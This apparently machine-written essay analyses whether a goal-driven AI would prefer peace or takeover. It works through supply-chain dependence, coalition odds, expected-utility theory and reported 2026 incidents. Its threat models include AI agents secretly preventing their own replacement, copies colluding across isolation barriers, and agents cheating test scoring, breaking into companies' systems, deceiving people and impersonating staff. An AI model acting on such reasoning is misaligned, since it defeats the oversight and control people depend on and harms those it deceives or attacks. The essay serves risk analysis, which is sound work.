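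Prompts can also change how models choose between earlier and later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future. Models that handled such prompts correctly also tended to prefer later rewards when they answered as AI decision makers.

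Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested more directly whether models take deadlines into account. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and stated a date by which the result had to count. When that date was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Their main test model, a small Qwen, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a few others chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Their results are mildly reassuring, because a deadline restrains an agent only if the agent takes it into account.

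These questions are all about money, so they are an imperfect measure of patience. A dollar today can earn interest, so even a perfectly patient agent should prefer $100 now to $101 in a year if the bank pays 5%. A model that advises someone to take the money now may also be predicting that person's preference rather than expressing its own.

Developers may be able to adjust a model's time preference directly. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compared Qwen3-32B's internal activity on short-term and long-term answers, then added the difference to its activity while it answered new questions. Without this change, a later payment had to be on average 2.67 times as large as an earlier one for the model to choose it, over delays from an hour to ten years. A strong shift towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34,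 and an equally strong shift towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

Mráz and Shenk also had the model plan trips of several days. A moderate push towards the long term made its itineraries more sensible, and pushes towards the short term made them worse. They tested only one model on one planning test, and the signal they added probably also carried things other than time, such as abstractness. But if short-sighted systems do plan worse, developers who want capable assistants will have a reason to make them look further ahead.

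## Dependence on people and on other AI systems

An AI that plans years ahead has to consider who will keep it running after it has won. People do most of that work now. They operate power stations, replace worn-out cooling pumps in data centres, and deliver spare parts by lorry. Making chips alone requires a long chain of specialists. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) traces this chain from the specialised mines that produce very pure quartz, through silicon wafers, to the lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips. If an agent killed everyone before it had robots for all these jobs, it would soon stop running.

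Globaia's atlas of this supply chain covers 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of these stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. If a war independently had a 2% chance of wrecking each of those 32 stages, the chance that all of them survived would be only 52%.

The supply chain is under strain even in peacetime. Cotra says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures AI companies' chips, is already not adding capacity fast enough to meet their demand. Some analysts now expect electricity, as well as chips, to limit AI's growth.

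Suppose a paperclip maker seizes every factory and computer in the world, kills everyone, and makes 100 units of paperclips in the first year. If a tenth of its remaining equipment fails each year and it can't make replacements, it will make about 1,000 units before production stops. Peaceful trade worth 20 units a year would match that total after 50 years. A patient agent should therefore reject this takeover even if it is certain to succeed.

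Some people think an AI could get by on much less. It could collect graphics chips from houses and data centres, keep them cool and free of dust, run them on solar panels, and use a few crude robots to build better ones. Chips can last for decades, so it would have time to rebuild the industry slowly. Sceptics reply that the robots need spare parts from that industry and would break down within weeks or months. An agent unsure who is right would usually do better to wait, since people are building the robots anyway.

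The agent also doesn't have to kill anyone. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did important physical work. Dependence on people is therefore a stronger argument against extermination than against takeover. It still makes takeover less valuable, because forced workers do less and may sabotage the machines. If a conquered workforce produced 70 units where a willing one would have produced 100, and peace was worth 40, the chance of success needed to break even would rise from 40% to 57%.

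In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that no agent can eliminate every possible obstacle to its goal, which is a broader reason to doubt that an AI could ever secure itself. A paperclip maker would have to prepare for hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots, sunspots and meteorites, as well as for every living person. Its precautions would also interfere with each other. Replacing wood with metal would keep out termites but allow rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would allow concrete rot. Heylighen argues that no computer could examine all the combinations, even one that used every particle in the universe.

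Heylighen is right about the complete list, but an agent doesn't need one. By his own estimate, a game of chess has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves, and computers beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of them. Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world and that a single rigid goal leaves an agent unable to tell what is relevant outside it. But a single-goal agent can adopt rules of thumb because they help it produce more paperclips. The agent would also face hurricanes and rust if it stayed at peace, so they give it little reason to prefer peace. Heylighen himself warns that AI systems able to copy themselves might come to compete with people for electricity.

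### How long AI will need people

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* presents a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could become self-sufficient. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

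Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee points out that a human hand is full of touch sensors and that a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need repairs after a few days. He also remembers writing about small delivery robots that worked well six years ago and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

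Cotra thinks poor control software limits robots more than poor hardware does, so progress in AI could make existing designs much more useful. She also mentions a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent system directs laboratory work and develops tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that might take decades too.

*How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, currently caps production at roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times what manufacturers make now, which implies an output of around 17,000. If output doubled every year, it would reach the cap in about five years and 10 million robots a year in a little over nine, provided somebody built the gearbox factories in time. Epoch AI says a new factory usually takes 10 to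 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

Workers' knowledge may be harder to replace than their physical labour. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on these skills because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn the rest by trial and error.

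An AI might need far fewer people than today's systems do long before it can manage without any. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She can imagine millions of robots doing most of the work while a few thousand people, wearing cameras and earpieces, follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks such a society would need many more people, because somebody has to be on site when, for example, a machine jams at a mine in Chile. This matters for takeover because an agent that needs only a few thousand helpers might find enough volunteers, or coerce them, which it couldn't easily do if it needed tens of millions.

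In a later post, Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three stages on the way to full automation. Today, output in every major industry would fall to zero if people stopped working. At adequacy, machines alone can just about produce something. At parity, losing the AI systems would slow an industry more than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if people left. Cotra expects that by supremacy, every country will rely on an automated military, and that AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to.

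A patient agent wouldn't have to wait that long. Suppose that after everyone died its robots could produce only 1% of today's output, but could double it every two years. Output would return to today's level in just over 13 years. An agent that discounts at 10% a year would lose around 70% of the value of the world's production by waiting 13 years for it, but the paperclip maker would lose very little, so it would need people only until its robots could keep production growing without them.

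The agent might have trouble knowing when its robots could keep industry running without people. People don't hand an industry over to machines that can barely run it, so the agent would have no full test to learn from, and a mistake would be fatal. If it is 90% sure that its robots can manage alone and could be 99% sure in two years, it should wait unless people are more than about 9% likely to replace it in the meantime.

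### What trade can promise

An AI that could do every job without people might still gain by hiring them. Suppose that in one day a robot can make 100 tonnes of steel or carry out 20 repairs, while a person can make 1 tonne or carry out 10 repairs. The AI has ten robots and needs 40 repairs a day. If two robots do the repairs, the other eight make 800 tonnes of steel. If all ten make steel, they produce 1,000 tonnes, and the AI can give four people 80 tonnes in exchange for doing the repairs. The AI keeps 920 tonnes, and the four people have 80 tonnes between them instead of the 4 they could have made themselves.

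Salib and Goldstein appeal to this comparative advantage. The robots are better at both jobs, but a robot gives up 5 tonnes of steel to do one repair, while a person gives up a tenth of a tonne. Any price per repair between those two figures leaves both sides better off than without trade.

The wage may still be too low to live on. Suppose better robots can do 200 repairs a day. A repair then costs the agent half a tonne of steel, so it will pay at most 5 tonnes for a person's day of work, down from 50. If food and housing cost the equivalent of 6 tonnes a day, people can't survive on their wages, even though they gain from every trade.

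Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough as well as ever, but once an engine could do the work for less than the cost of feeding and housing a horse, farmers stopped breeding them and sold many for slaughter.

Unlike horses, people own land and companies. Barnett expects them to keep much of that wealth under laws that AI systems inherit from us, even if their labour is worth very little. But a commenter on Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* doubts that a society has much reason to protect people who consume a great deal and produce little, citing landlords, whom communist governments often dispossessed or killed.

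Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than theft, which is also an option for a strong enough agent. Feeding one person takes roughly a fifth of a hectare of cropland. Solar panels on that land might supply an average of 20 kilowatts, enough to run 40 robots that use half a kilowatt each. If the agent has spare robots but is short of energy, it would prefer hiring a farmer to taking his field only if his labour were worth more than that of 40 robots.

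The post *But why would the AI kill us?* goes further and suggests that an AI might prefer drones to people because drones don't need to be paid. One commenter on the post thinks the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50% than to 99%.

### Whether one system could hold most of the power

An agent with no further use for people may still have to deal with other AI systems. Barnett argues that no single system is likely to be able to take over, because one actor rarely holds more than, say, 80% of the power. The richest person owns well under 1% of the world's wealth, and the United States, the largest economy, produces about a quarter of the world's output. Barnett sees no reason to expect AI to be different, since competing companies will train different systems and then adapt them to different jobs.

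These comparisons come from a world in which the leaders grew only somewhat faster than everyone else. AI could widen the gaps. If one group of countries doubled its resources every two years and an equally rich rival doubled its own every four, the first group would have ten times the resources of the second after about 13 years. One of Barnett's critics thinks a tenfold lead would be enough to conquer the planet, though he imagines the conqueror as a superpower with billions of robots rather than a lone machine.

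Another critic suggests comparing species instead of countries. People and their livestock make up about 96% of the total weight of all mammals, though people never acted as a single group. Spain conquered much of the Americas while it was fighting England, and AI systems might also take control from people while competing with each other. This is a serious problem for Barnett's argument, because competition between AI systems protects people only if at least one of those systems aims to protect them.

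Barnett's critics also expect AI systems to combine. Engineers already merge models by averaging their weights, and two companies could train a new model on their combined data. Barnett replies that merging agents with different goals is harder. An AI that makes paperclips and one that makes staples would have to build a successor that reliably pursued both goals in the agreed proportions, and each would have to be sure that the other hadn't cheated. He expects AI systems to get better at this gradually, so that people see power becoming concentrated and can step in. This is optimistic, because people saw the harms of climate change decades ago and have still found it hard to act.

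Copies of one system might not need to merge. Barnett doubts that they would automatically act together, because each copy may care about itself. That depends on the goal. If each copy wants paperclips in its own warehouse, the copies are rivals. But the paperclip maker wants paperclips to exist, wherever they are and whoever makes them, so all its copies want the same thing, and one would accept being shut down if that helped another succeed. They would still need to communicate, and an engineer in the discussion proposes to prevent this by keeping systems on separate networks and giving them short memories. Such barriers can fail, as they did in 2026 when hundreds of supposedly isolated agents acted together.

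### Dividing the prize

Systems with different goals can also cooperate, but then they have to share what they win. Suppose ten AI systems each own 5% of the world's resources and people own the other half. If the ten defeat people in a war that destroys a tenth of everything, and divide the rest equally, each gets 9%. If failure would leave them with nothing, they need a chance of success above about 56% to gain on average. One system trying to seize everything alone would need a chance above only about 6%, but it would have to defeat the other nine as well as people.

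In general, let n systems each own b in peace and share a prize S equally after a victory. Each member then gets S/n, so the break-even odds are

q = nb / S

The product nb is the total wealth the members already own, so adding members makes the attempt less attractive only if they bring wealth with them.

| What ten AI systems own in peace | Each system's share after victory | Break-even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
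| 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 56% |
| 80% | 9% | 89% |
| 90% | 9% | 100% |

The most dangerous coalition is therefore one whose members own almost nothing. AI systems without legal rights would own almost nothing, and some of Barnett's critics expect such shared grievances to unite them against people. Barnett calls this a significant issue and proposes giving AI systems legal rights. The table supports his proposal, as long as the systems expect to keep what they earn.

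Distrust makes a coalition even less attractive. If each member expects a 30% chance that the others will exclude it from the gains after they win, its expected share falls from 9% to 6.3%, and the break-even odds in the second row rise from 56% to 79%. Members may also inform on each other beforehand, since people would reward a warning well. If each of the ten has a 95% chance of staying silent, there is a 60% chance that they all do. Copies of the paperclip maker largely avoid both problems, because a copy gains nothing by taking paperclips from another copy.

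A weak member that helps to strip people of their property may also make its own property less safe, because it could be the next target. Barnett expects agents of unequal power to support a system of law for reasons like this. But strong parties can respect each other's claims while ignoring everyone else's. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa, and no African government took part.

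### Does the argument prove too much?

Barnett thinks the usual argument for AI takeover proves too much. If agents that don't share your values have good reason to overthrow you as soon as they are powerful, he argues, people should have attempted many more violent takeovers than they have. Almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't disempowered him.

Dung replies that people are a poor comparison. He thinks a human agent who was perfectly unified, cared nothing for anyone else's freedom or welfare, and had enough power would plausibly try to take control of humanity. He finds the outcome hard to predict if the agent lacks either the unity or the complete indifference. Barnett answers that economists routinely model strangers as caring nothing for each other and still don't predict constant war, because fighting would leave them worse off than bargaining.

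Another participant in the same discussion points out that people do fight wars, and thinks they would fight more without empathy. Barnett doubts that empathy explains today's relative peace, since people had it in 1500 too, when war was more common. He suggests that people now have more to lose and depend more on trade, but he isn't confident of any explanation.

The peacefulness of ordinary people is weak evidence about how a much more powerful agent would behave. Hardly anyone has ever had a realistic chance of seizing the world, and an attempt would almost certainly have ended in ruin. An agent with such poor odds would not try even if it cared nothing for others. Cases in which one side was far stronger are more informative.

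Those cases are much less comforting. When Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Afterwards the Spanish depended on local people to work the fields and mines, but this didn't protect the local people, because the Spanish forced them to work. An AI that needed human labour might also look for human allies, and might force everyone else to work after it had won.

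Barnett regards colonial conquest as war between societies that had separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AI systems will develop within our institutions. He also suspects that the colonisation of Africa wasn't very profitable for Europeans, and that trade would have served them better. If so, colonisation was a mistake that a careful maximiser would avoid, but it also shows that a strong party can misjudge the gains from conquest.

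Great inequality of power doesn't always lead to conquest either. San Marino has about 34,000 people and lies entirely inside Italy, which could easily occupy it. Italy would gain almost nothing by doing so and would damage its relations with the rest of Europe. The example fits Barnett's view that shared institutions restrain the strong, but it would be stronger evidence if San Marino had something that Italy badly wanted.

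Some people argue from evolutionary biology and game theory that even a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could wipe out most jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. We ignore most plankton. On this view, greater ability shouldn't make destruction more likely, because it also makes the alternatives easier. An AI short of electricity might invent a better way of generating it instead of seizing our power stations.

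Counting peaceful relations between species is a poor way to estimate the risk, even though ability alone doesn't determine that risk. Most pairs of species never compete for anything, and the species we can count today are the ones that survived, which excludes the mammoth and the dodo. The bees that people protect are useful to us because we have no cheap substitute for pollination. Their safety depends on having no such substitute, a condition that horses stopped meeting.

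One species can harm another without any hostility when both need the same land. People who clear a rainforest for timber or pasture usually have nothing against the animals in it, but the animals die because they lose their home. A paperclip-making AI would be just as indifferent to us, and it would want our steel, fields and power stations.

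## What the arguments leave open about AI systems

An agent that wants people's steel and power stations can try to take some without trying to take over the world. It might resist a single shutdown, get into a computer its developers closed to it, or use extra computing power without permission. Carlsmith's comparison applies to these acts too.

### Smaller acts of power-seeking

Much of the case for peace depends on nearly everyone resisting the agent and on failure ruining it. This fairly describes an attempt to seize the world, but smaller acts provoke less resistance and often have milder consequences.

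Suppose an agent will make 50 units of paperclips if people leave it running, but expects a 20% chance that they will replace it with a system that makes none. Behaving well then has an expected value of 40 units. If a successful takeover yields 100 units and a failed one yields 0, attempting takeover is better only when the chance of success is above 40%. The agent puts its chance at 5%, so it rightly rejects the idea.

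It could also secretly prevent its own replacement. If this works, it makes the full 50 units. If people notice, they supervise it more tightly and it makes 35. The break-even probability of success is (40 − 35)/(50 − 35), or 33%. An agent that thinks it has a 60% chance of succeeding should go ahead, because it would make 44 units on average, compared with 40 if it doesn't try.

| Option | Success | Failure | Behaving well | Break-even odds | Agent's odds |
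| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take over the world | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% | 5% |
| Prevent its replacement, with supervision if caught | 50 | 35 | 40 | 33% | 60% |
| Prevent its replacement, with shutdown if caught | 50 | 0 | 40 | 80% | 60% |

The agent can prevent its replacement without attempting takeover, so once it has that option, its best alternative to takeover is worth 44 instead of 40. This makes takeover slightly less attractive, but only because the agent has another way to defy its developers. Showing that takeover isn't utility-maximising is therefore no evidence that the agent will obey them.

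The last row suggests shutting down any system that people catch breaking the rules. This works on an agent that hasn't broken any yet, but an agent that has, and expects people to find out, gains nothing by staying peaceful. Its break-even odds for a takeover fall to zero, so even a 5% chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. If smaller offences carried milder penalties, the agent would still have something to lose by attempting a takeover.

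Small acts also give people more warning than a takeover attempt, which might give them none. An agent is likely to repeat small acts, and if it breaks a rule once a week with a 5% chance of being caught each time, people have a 93% chance of catching it at least once in a year.

Carlsmith notes that an AI system might start out wanting only somewhat more freedom or resources and end up taking over, though he expects such scenarios to involve a direct attempt at some point. Whether small gains lead to an attempt depends on how much they improve the agent's prospects in peace and its odds of winning. An agent that has made itself safe from replacement expects 50 from peace, so it needs a 50% chance of winning the world instead of 40%. If it has also gained enough computers to raise its odds from 5% to 60%, it should attack.

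### Getting most of the world lawfully

A takeover attempt, by definition, goes against the will of those who now hold power. An AI system that trades, saves and invests may end up with most of the world's wealth without acting against their will, and the comparison counts that wealth as part of the peaceful alternative.

Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 20% a year while people's grow by 3%. The AI systems will own half of everything after about 30 years and 90% after about 44. By then people will be nearly four times as rich as at the start but own only a tenth of the total. The argument for peace is strong for an agent that could count on the whole 90% for itself. If failure would leave it with nothing, it would need at least a 90% chance of victory to prefer fighting.

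Barnett concedes that this could happen, and that some peaceful futures would be close to worthless, such as one in which a civilisation of AI systems that cannot feel anything spreads between galaxies. But he considers a lawful takeover much better than a violent one, and "not very bad" in itself. He asks us to imagine silicon robots that act like people and feel happiness and pain exactly as people do. If they earned most of the world's wealth honestly, he thinks we would have no more reason to object than if some group of people had done so. He thinks anyone who fears a peaceful takeover should be able to name a morally important difference between these robots and the AI systems they have in mind.

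People who replied to Barnett were less relaxed. One thought that a future run largely by AI systems could well be desirable, but was still alarmed by the prospect of a nonviolent takeover. He compared AI developers to people raising a nursery of babies who they know will be enormously influential. Such people would have a special duty to take care over how the babies turned out, whatever rights the babies had. Another pointed to the extinction of the Neanderthals, which he attributed largely to our species and which required no single violent event. Barnett accepted that humans could also go extinct, but considered this a much weaker claim than the one he was disputing.

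A third critic argued that something can be lawful and peaceful without being voluntary in any sense we care about. He imagined AI systems devising an ideology so compelling that people willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy. Barnett answered that honest persuasion is very hard to tell apart from propaganda in speculative cases, and that most realistic cases would fall between the two. That is probably true, but it makes the problem worse, because people might hand over control without being able to tell whether they had been manipulated.

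Barnett's robots are also very unlike a paperclip maker. They have lives of their own that are presumably worth living, and he expects real AI systems to have minds at least as rich as ours. A paperclip maker that bought the galaxies fairly would still fill them with paperclips, which is close to the kind of future he concedes would be worthless. His optimism therefore depends on AI systems valuing better things than paperclips.

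### Agents that misjudge their chances

The case for peace also assumes that the agent's estimates are roughly accurate. If they aren't, it may attempt a takeover that doesn't pay.

Errors in estimating the chance of a successful takeover become more dangerous as the number of AI systems grows. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success but is worth making only if that chance is above 40%. A hundred systems each estimate the chance, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Each system has only about a 2% chance of producing an estimate above 40%, but if the errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one system will. That system will attempt a takeover, with a 20% chance of success.

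Other systems will underrate their chances and pass up attempts that would have paid. These errors don't cancel out the first kind, because a cautious system does nothing to stop a reckless one. (If the hundred systems are all copies of one model, they will probably share its errors. The chance that any of them attacks is then nearer 2%, but they may all attack together.)

An agent that correctly estimates its chance of winning can also attack by mistake if it underestimates what it would get from peace. Suppose people would let it make 40 units, but it expects only 5 because it thinks they will shut it down. A 20% chance of winning 100 units then looks better than peace, so it will attack. People can try to correct this mistake by treating AI systems predictably, but an agent that misreads their intentions may also misread their attempt to reassure it.

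Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes stranger mistakes in his 26 January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. One warning, which *Soup of numbers and operations* quotes, is that an AI model might conclude that it is playing a video game and has to defeat all the other players, meaning humanity. Amodei adds that models could develop paranoid or violent personalities during training, and he doesn't regard any of this as exactly power-seeking. A model that thinks the world is a game could weigh its options correctly and still cause a catastrophe. Making peace more valuable would do little to restrain it, because it wouldn't believe the peace was real.

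### Whether AI systems maximise expected utility

The paperclip maker always chooses whatever yields the most expected paperclips. Real AI systems might not maximise expected utility at all, let alone for a single goal. Adam Bales examines step by step a well-known argument that sufficiently capable systems will maximise expected utility.

The argument starts with an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. It prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap its apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for the original apple, leaving the agent with what it had at the start, minus three pence. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to the argument, developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and a competent system won't fall for money pumps. A mathematical theorem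 then shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions will act as if maximising expected utility.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) rejects every step. There are money-pump arguments for three of the four conditions: that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences don't run in circles, and that adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options doesn't reverse its choice. There is none for the fourth, continuity, which requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of C, to B.

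Suppose an agent prefers ruling the world to peace, and peace to being shut down. If it would never accept any risk of shutdown, even one in a trillion, it violates continuity, and it would refuse to attempt takeover unless it was certain to win. Bales shows that such an agent would pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which looks odd, but nobody can use this to inflict a guaranteed loss on it. An agent could also violate continuity in the opposite direction, by risking shutdown for any chance of ruling the world, however small. So even if we know that an agent will avoid money pumps, we can't infer which of these agents developers will get.

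Bales also doubts that competent systems will avoid every money pump. A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. This happens on a three-member board if Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Many companies still decide this way despite fierce competition, presumably because few people exploit the weakness or because voting has other advantages.

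An AI system might be in a similar position. To exploit its preferences, someone would have to know them, want to take advantage of them, and control the relevant goods. A swindler could more easily lie to it, which works just as well on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Consistency also takes computing power and training effort that developers could use to improve other skills. Bales therefore expects training to push AI systems only some way towards maximising expected utility, perhaps mainly in the situations they meet most often. Chances to take over the world are rare, so we have particularly little reason to expect an AI system to come close to maximising expected utility when it gets one.

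Even if an AI system did maximise expected utility, we could predict nothing about its behaviour from that alone. The fruit trader's victim might value having a banana on Monday, a carrot on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday, in which case its three pence bought what it wanted. Since we can always find some utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, Bales argues that we need to know what sort of outcomes the system values. An agent that gets one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, would probably want resources and survival, but one that only values following its instructions in the next hour might not. Similarly, we can't use the break-even formula to predict whether an agent will attack until we supply S, F and B.

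Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who studies the future of AI, suggests in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that real systems might instead be pseudo-agents, machines that push towards some goal without being utility maximisers. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees but will never try to secure a fuel supply for its heating. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, go north". It would tidy reliably in the houses it was built for, but it would not search for new and alarming ways to make houses tidier.

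Buyers might prefer AI systems that are not strong maximisers. They want a machine that can pursue an objective by itself, but a strong maximiser could cause havoc if its goal were slightly wrong. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the most profitable degree of goal-pursuit to be higher than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people, but sees no reason to think it is extreme.

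A pseudo-agent might still notice its inconsistencies and correct them. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure towards maximising, but doubts that it reliably produces a maximiser. For example, a system might rank apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. If it notices that it is undecided about oranges and pears and ranks them level, its preferences still run in a circle. We can only learn how strong the pressure is, and how much of it would be dangerous, by studying real systems.

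Grace thought we might see an economy in which most customers wanted systems that turn one kind of input into another without trying to change the world. But by 2026, developers were running agents that worked by themselves for days. Demand for systems that pursue goals was therefore stronger than she had imagined, though working this way doesn't make those agents maximisers.

Amodei makes a similar objection from experience. In his January essay, he says the pessimistic case tacitly assumes that AI models single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found their models "vastly more psychologically complex", with something like a range of personas. He has also become sceptical of predicting AI behaviour from first principles, after seeing many tidy theories turn out wrong. He still takes a more moderate version of the risk seriously.

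A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, replies that single-mindedness is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. An agent may value many things, but if the returns from some level off sooner than others, it will turn almost the whole universe into the one whose returns level off most slowly. Suppose an agent's utility is √x + ln(1 + y), where x is the amount of resources it uses for paperclips and y the amount for staples. With ten units of resources, it uses about four for staples. With a trillion, it uses about two million for staples, or 0.0002%, and the rest for paperclips.

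The reply's mathematics is right, and it shows that having several goals wouldn't by itself make an agent that took over the world any gentler. But it covers what the agent would do with the universe after a takeover, not whether it would attempt one. If the returns from everything the agent values level off towards a ceiling, the agent is risk-averse in resources and may still prefer a modest share to a gamble on the rest. The reply also assumes that the agent maximises a sum of this kind, which Bales and Grace dispute.

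Another of Amodei's critics argues that an AI system without a tendency to seek power won't be able to do the hardest things people want from it. The critic adds that even if it could, somebody else could easily build a stronger system that did seek power. A defender of Amodei replies with the example of an agent that writes software. The agent might understand that conquering the world would raise the chance that the software gets written and still not try to do it, because its training shaped it to write good code, not to maximise that chance. People also often understand a clever argument without acting on it.

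The defender's example is plausible for many tasks, but he admits he wouldn't want to rely on it when building a very powerful AI system. The critic's point about a stronger rival is harder to answer, but it concerns what people will choose to build. Neither side's argument settles whether a system that doesn't maximise is safer. Such a system may ignore a takeover that would serve its goals, since it isn't looking for one, or attempt one that wouldn't, out of habit, loyalty or confusion. In the second case, a good peaceful alternative may not restrain it.

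### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

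Most of the agents apparently wanted to understand how the test's automated scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Many had a task impossible to complete as instructed. Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The agents knew that their actions were unethical and outside their task.

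This is clear evidence that AI systems will take serious unauthorised action to reach a goal, and it fits the account of smaller acts. An agent with an impossible task will fail if it behaves and fail if its cheating doesn't work, so B equals F and any chance of success is enough. Some agents believed that they had already spoiled their own results, and reasoned that they had little left to lose by running risky experiments for the others. (A written chain of reasoning isn't proof that an agent calculates in this way, but the resemblance is striking.)

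Hundreds of agents helped attack the company largely because they misunderstood a test. They had already found a general way to produce the answers, but thought the scoring would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues found that it did not. The attack therefore gives little support to the idea that capable systems will at least calculate correctly before doing harm.

The cooperation is a bigger problem for the argument that AI systems would make unreliable allies. Agents shared what they found, divided up the work, and sometimes gave up their own chances so that the group could get information. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training some agents to collaborate might partly explain this. Agents also lost nothing by sharing information, whereas allies sharing a conquered world would each get less of it. Still, people can't count on distrust to stop AI systems from cooperating.

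As far as anyone has found, the agents wanted to pass a test, and they sought control over Hugging Face's computers to do that. None of this shows that they wanted to take over the world, and Wijk and colleagues report no plan to do so. Their findings don't rule out that the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because the researchers agreed with OpenAI not to investigate that question.

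OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A paperclip maker's conquest of the world would also be a by-product of making paperclips, so this description is less reassuring than it sounds. But the two goals differ in how much control they reward. An agent has little use for the rest of the world once it has passed its test, whereas a paperclip maker would never have enough paperclips to stop.

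Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, draws a darker conclusion than the joint report. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company, while governments and armies came to depend on its systems. Her halfway estimate is a personal impression, and most of the later steps haven't happened. But her account shows how small acts could add up to a takeover without an early decision to seize the world.

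The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour on a smaller scale in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to deceive people, and one left messages offering to work with other agents. The most serious attempts failed, and the investigation has found no real-world harm.

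AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task it had set them. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards, and mistakes in the instructions sometimes led the agents to think that no permitted solution existed. But some acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions affected real people. If an agent thought the exercise was fictional, its actions would show poor judgement but would be little evidence of what it would do to people it believed were real.

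Both cases came from tests that invited aggressive behaviour, as did a third in October. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them then tried to get into Epoch AI's systems, and some posed as its employees. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this. Because the agents were told never to give up, stopping would have counted as failure, so their persistence is weak evidence of what the same model would do with an ordinary request.

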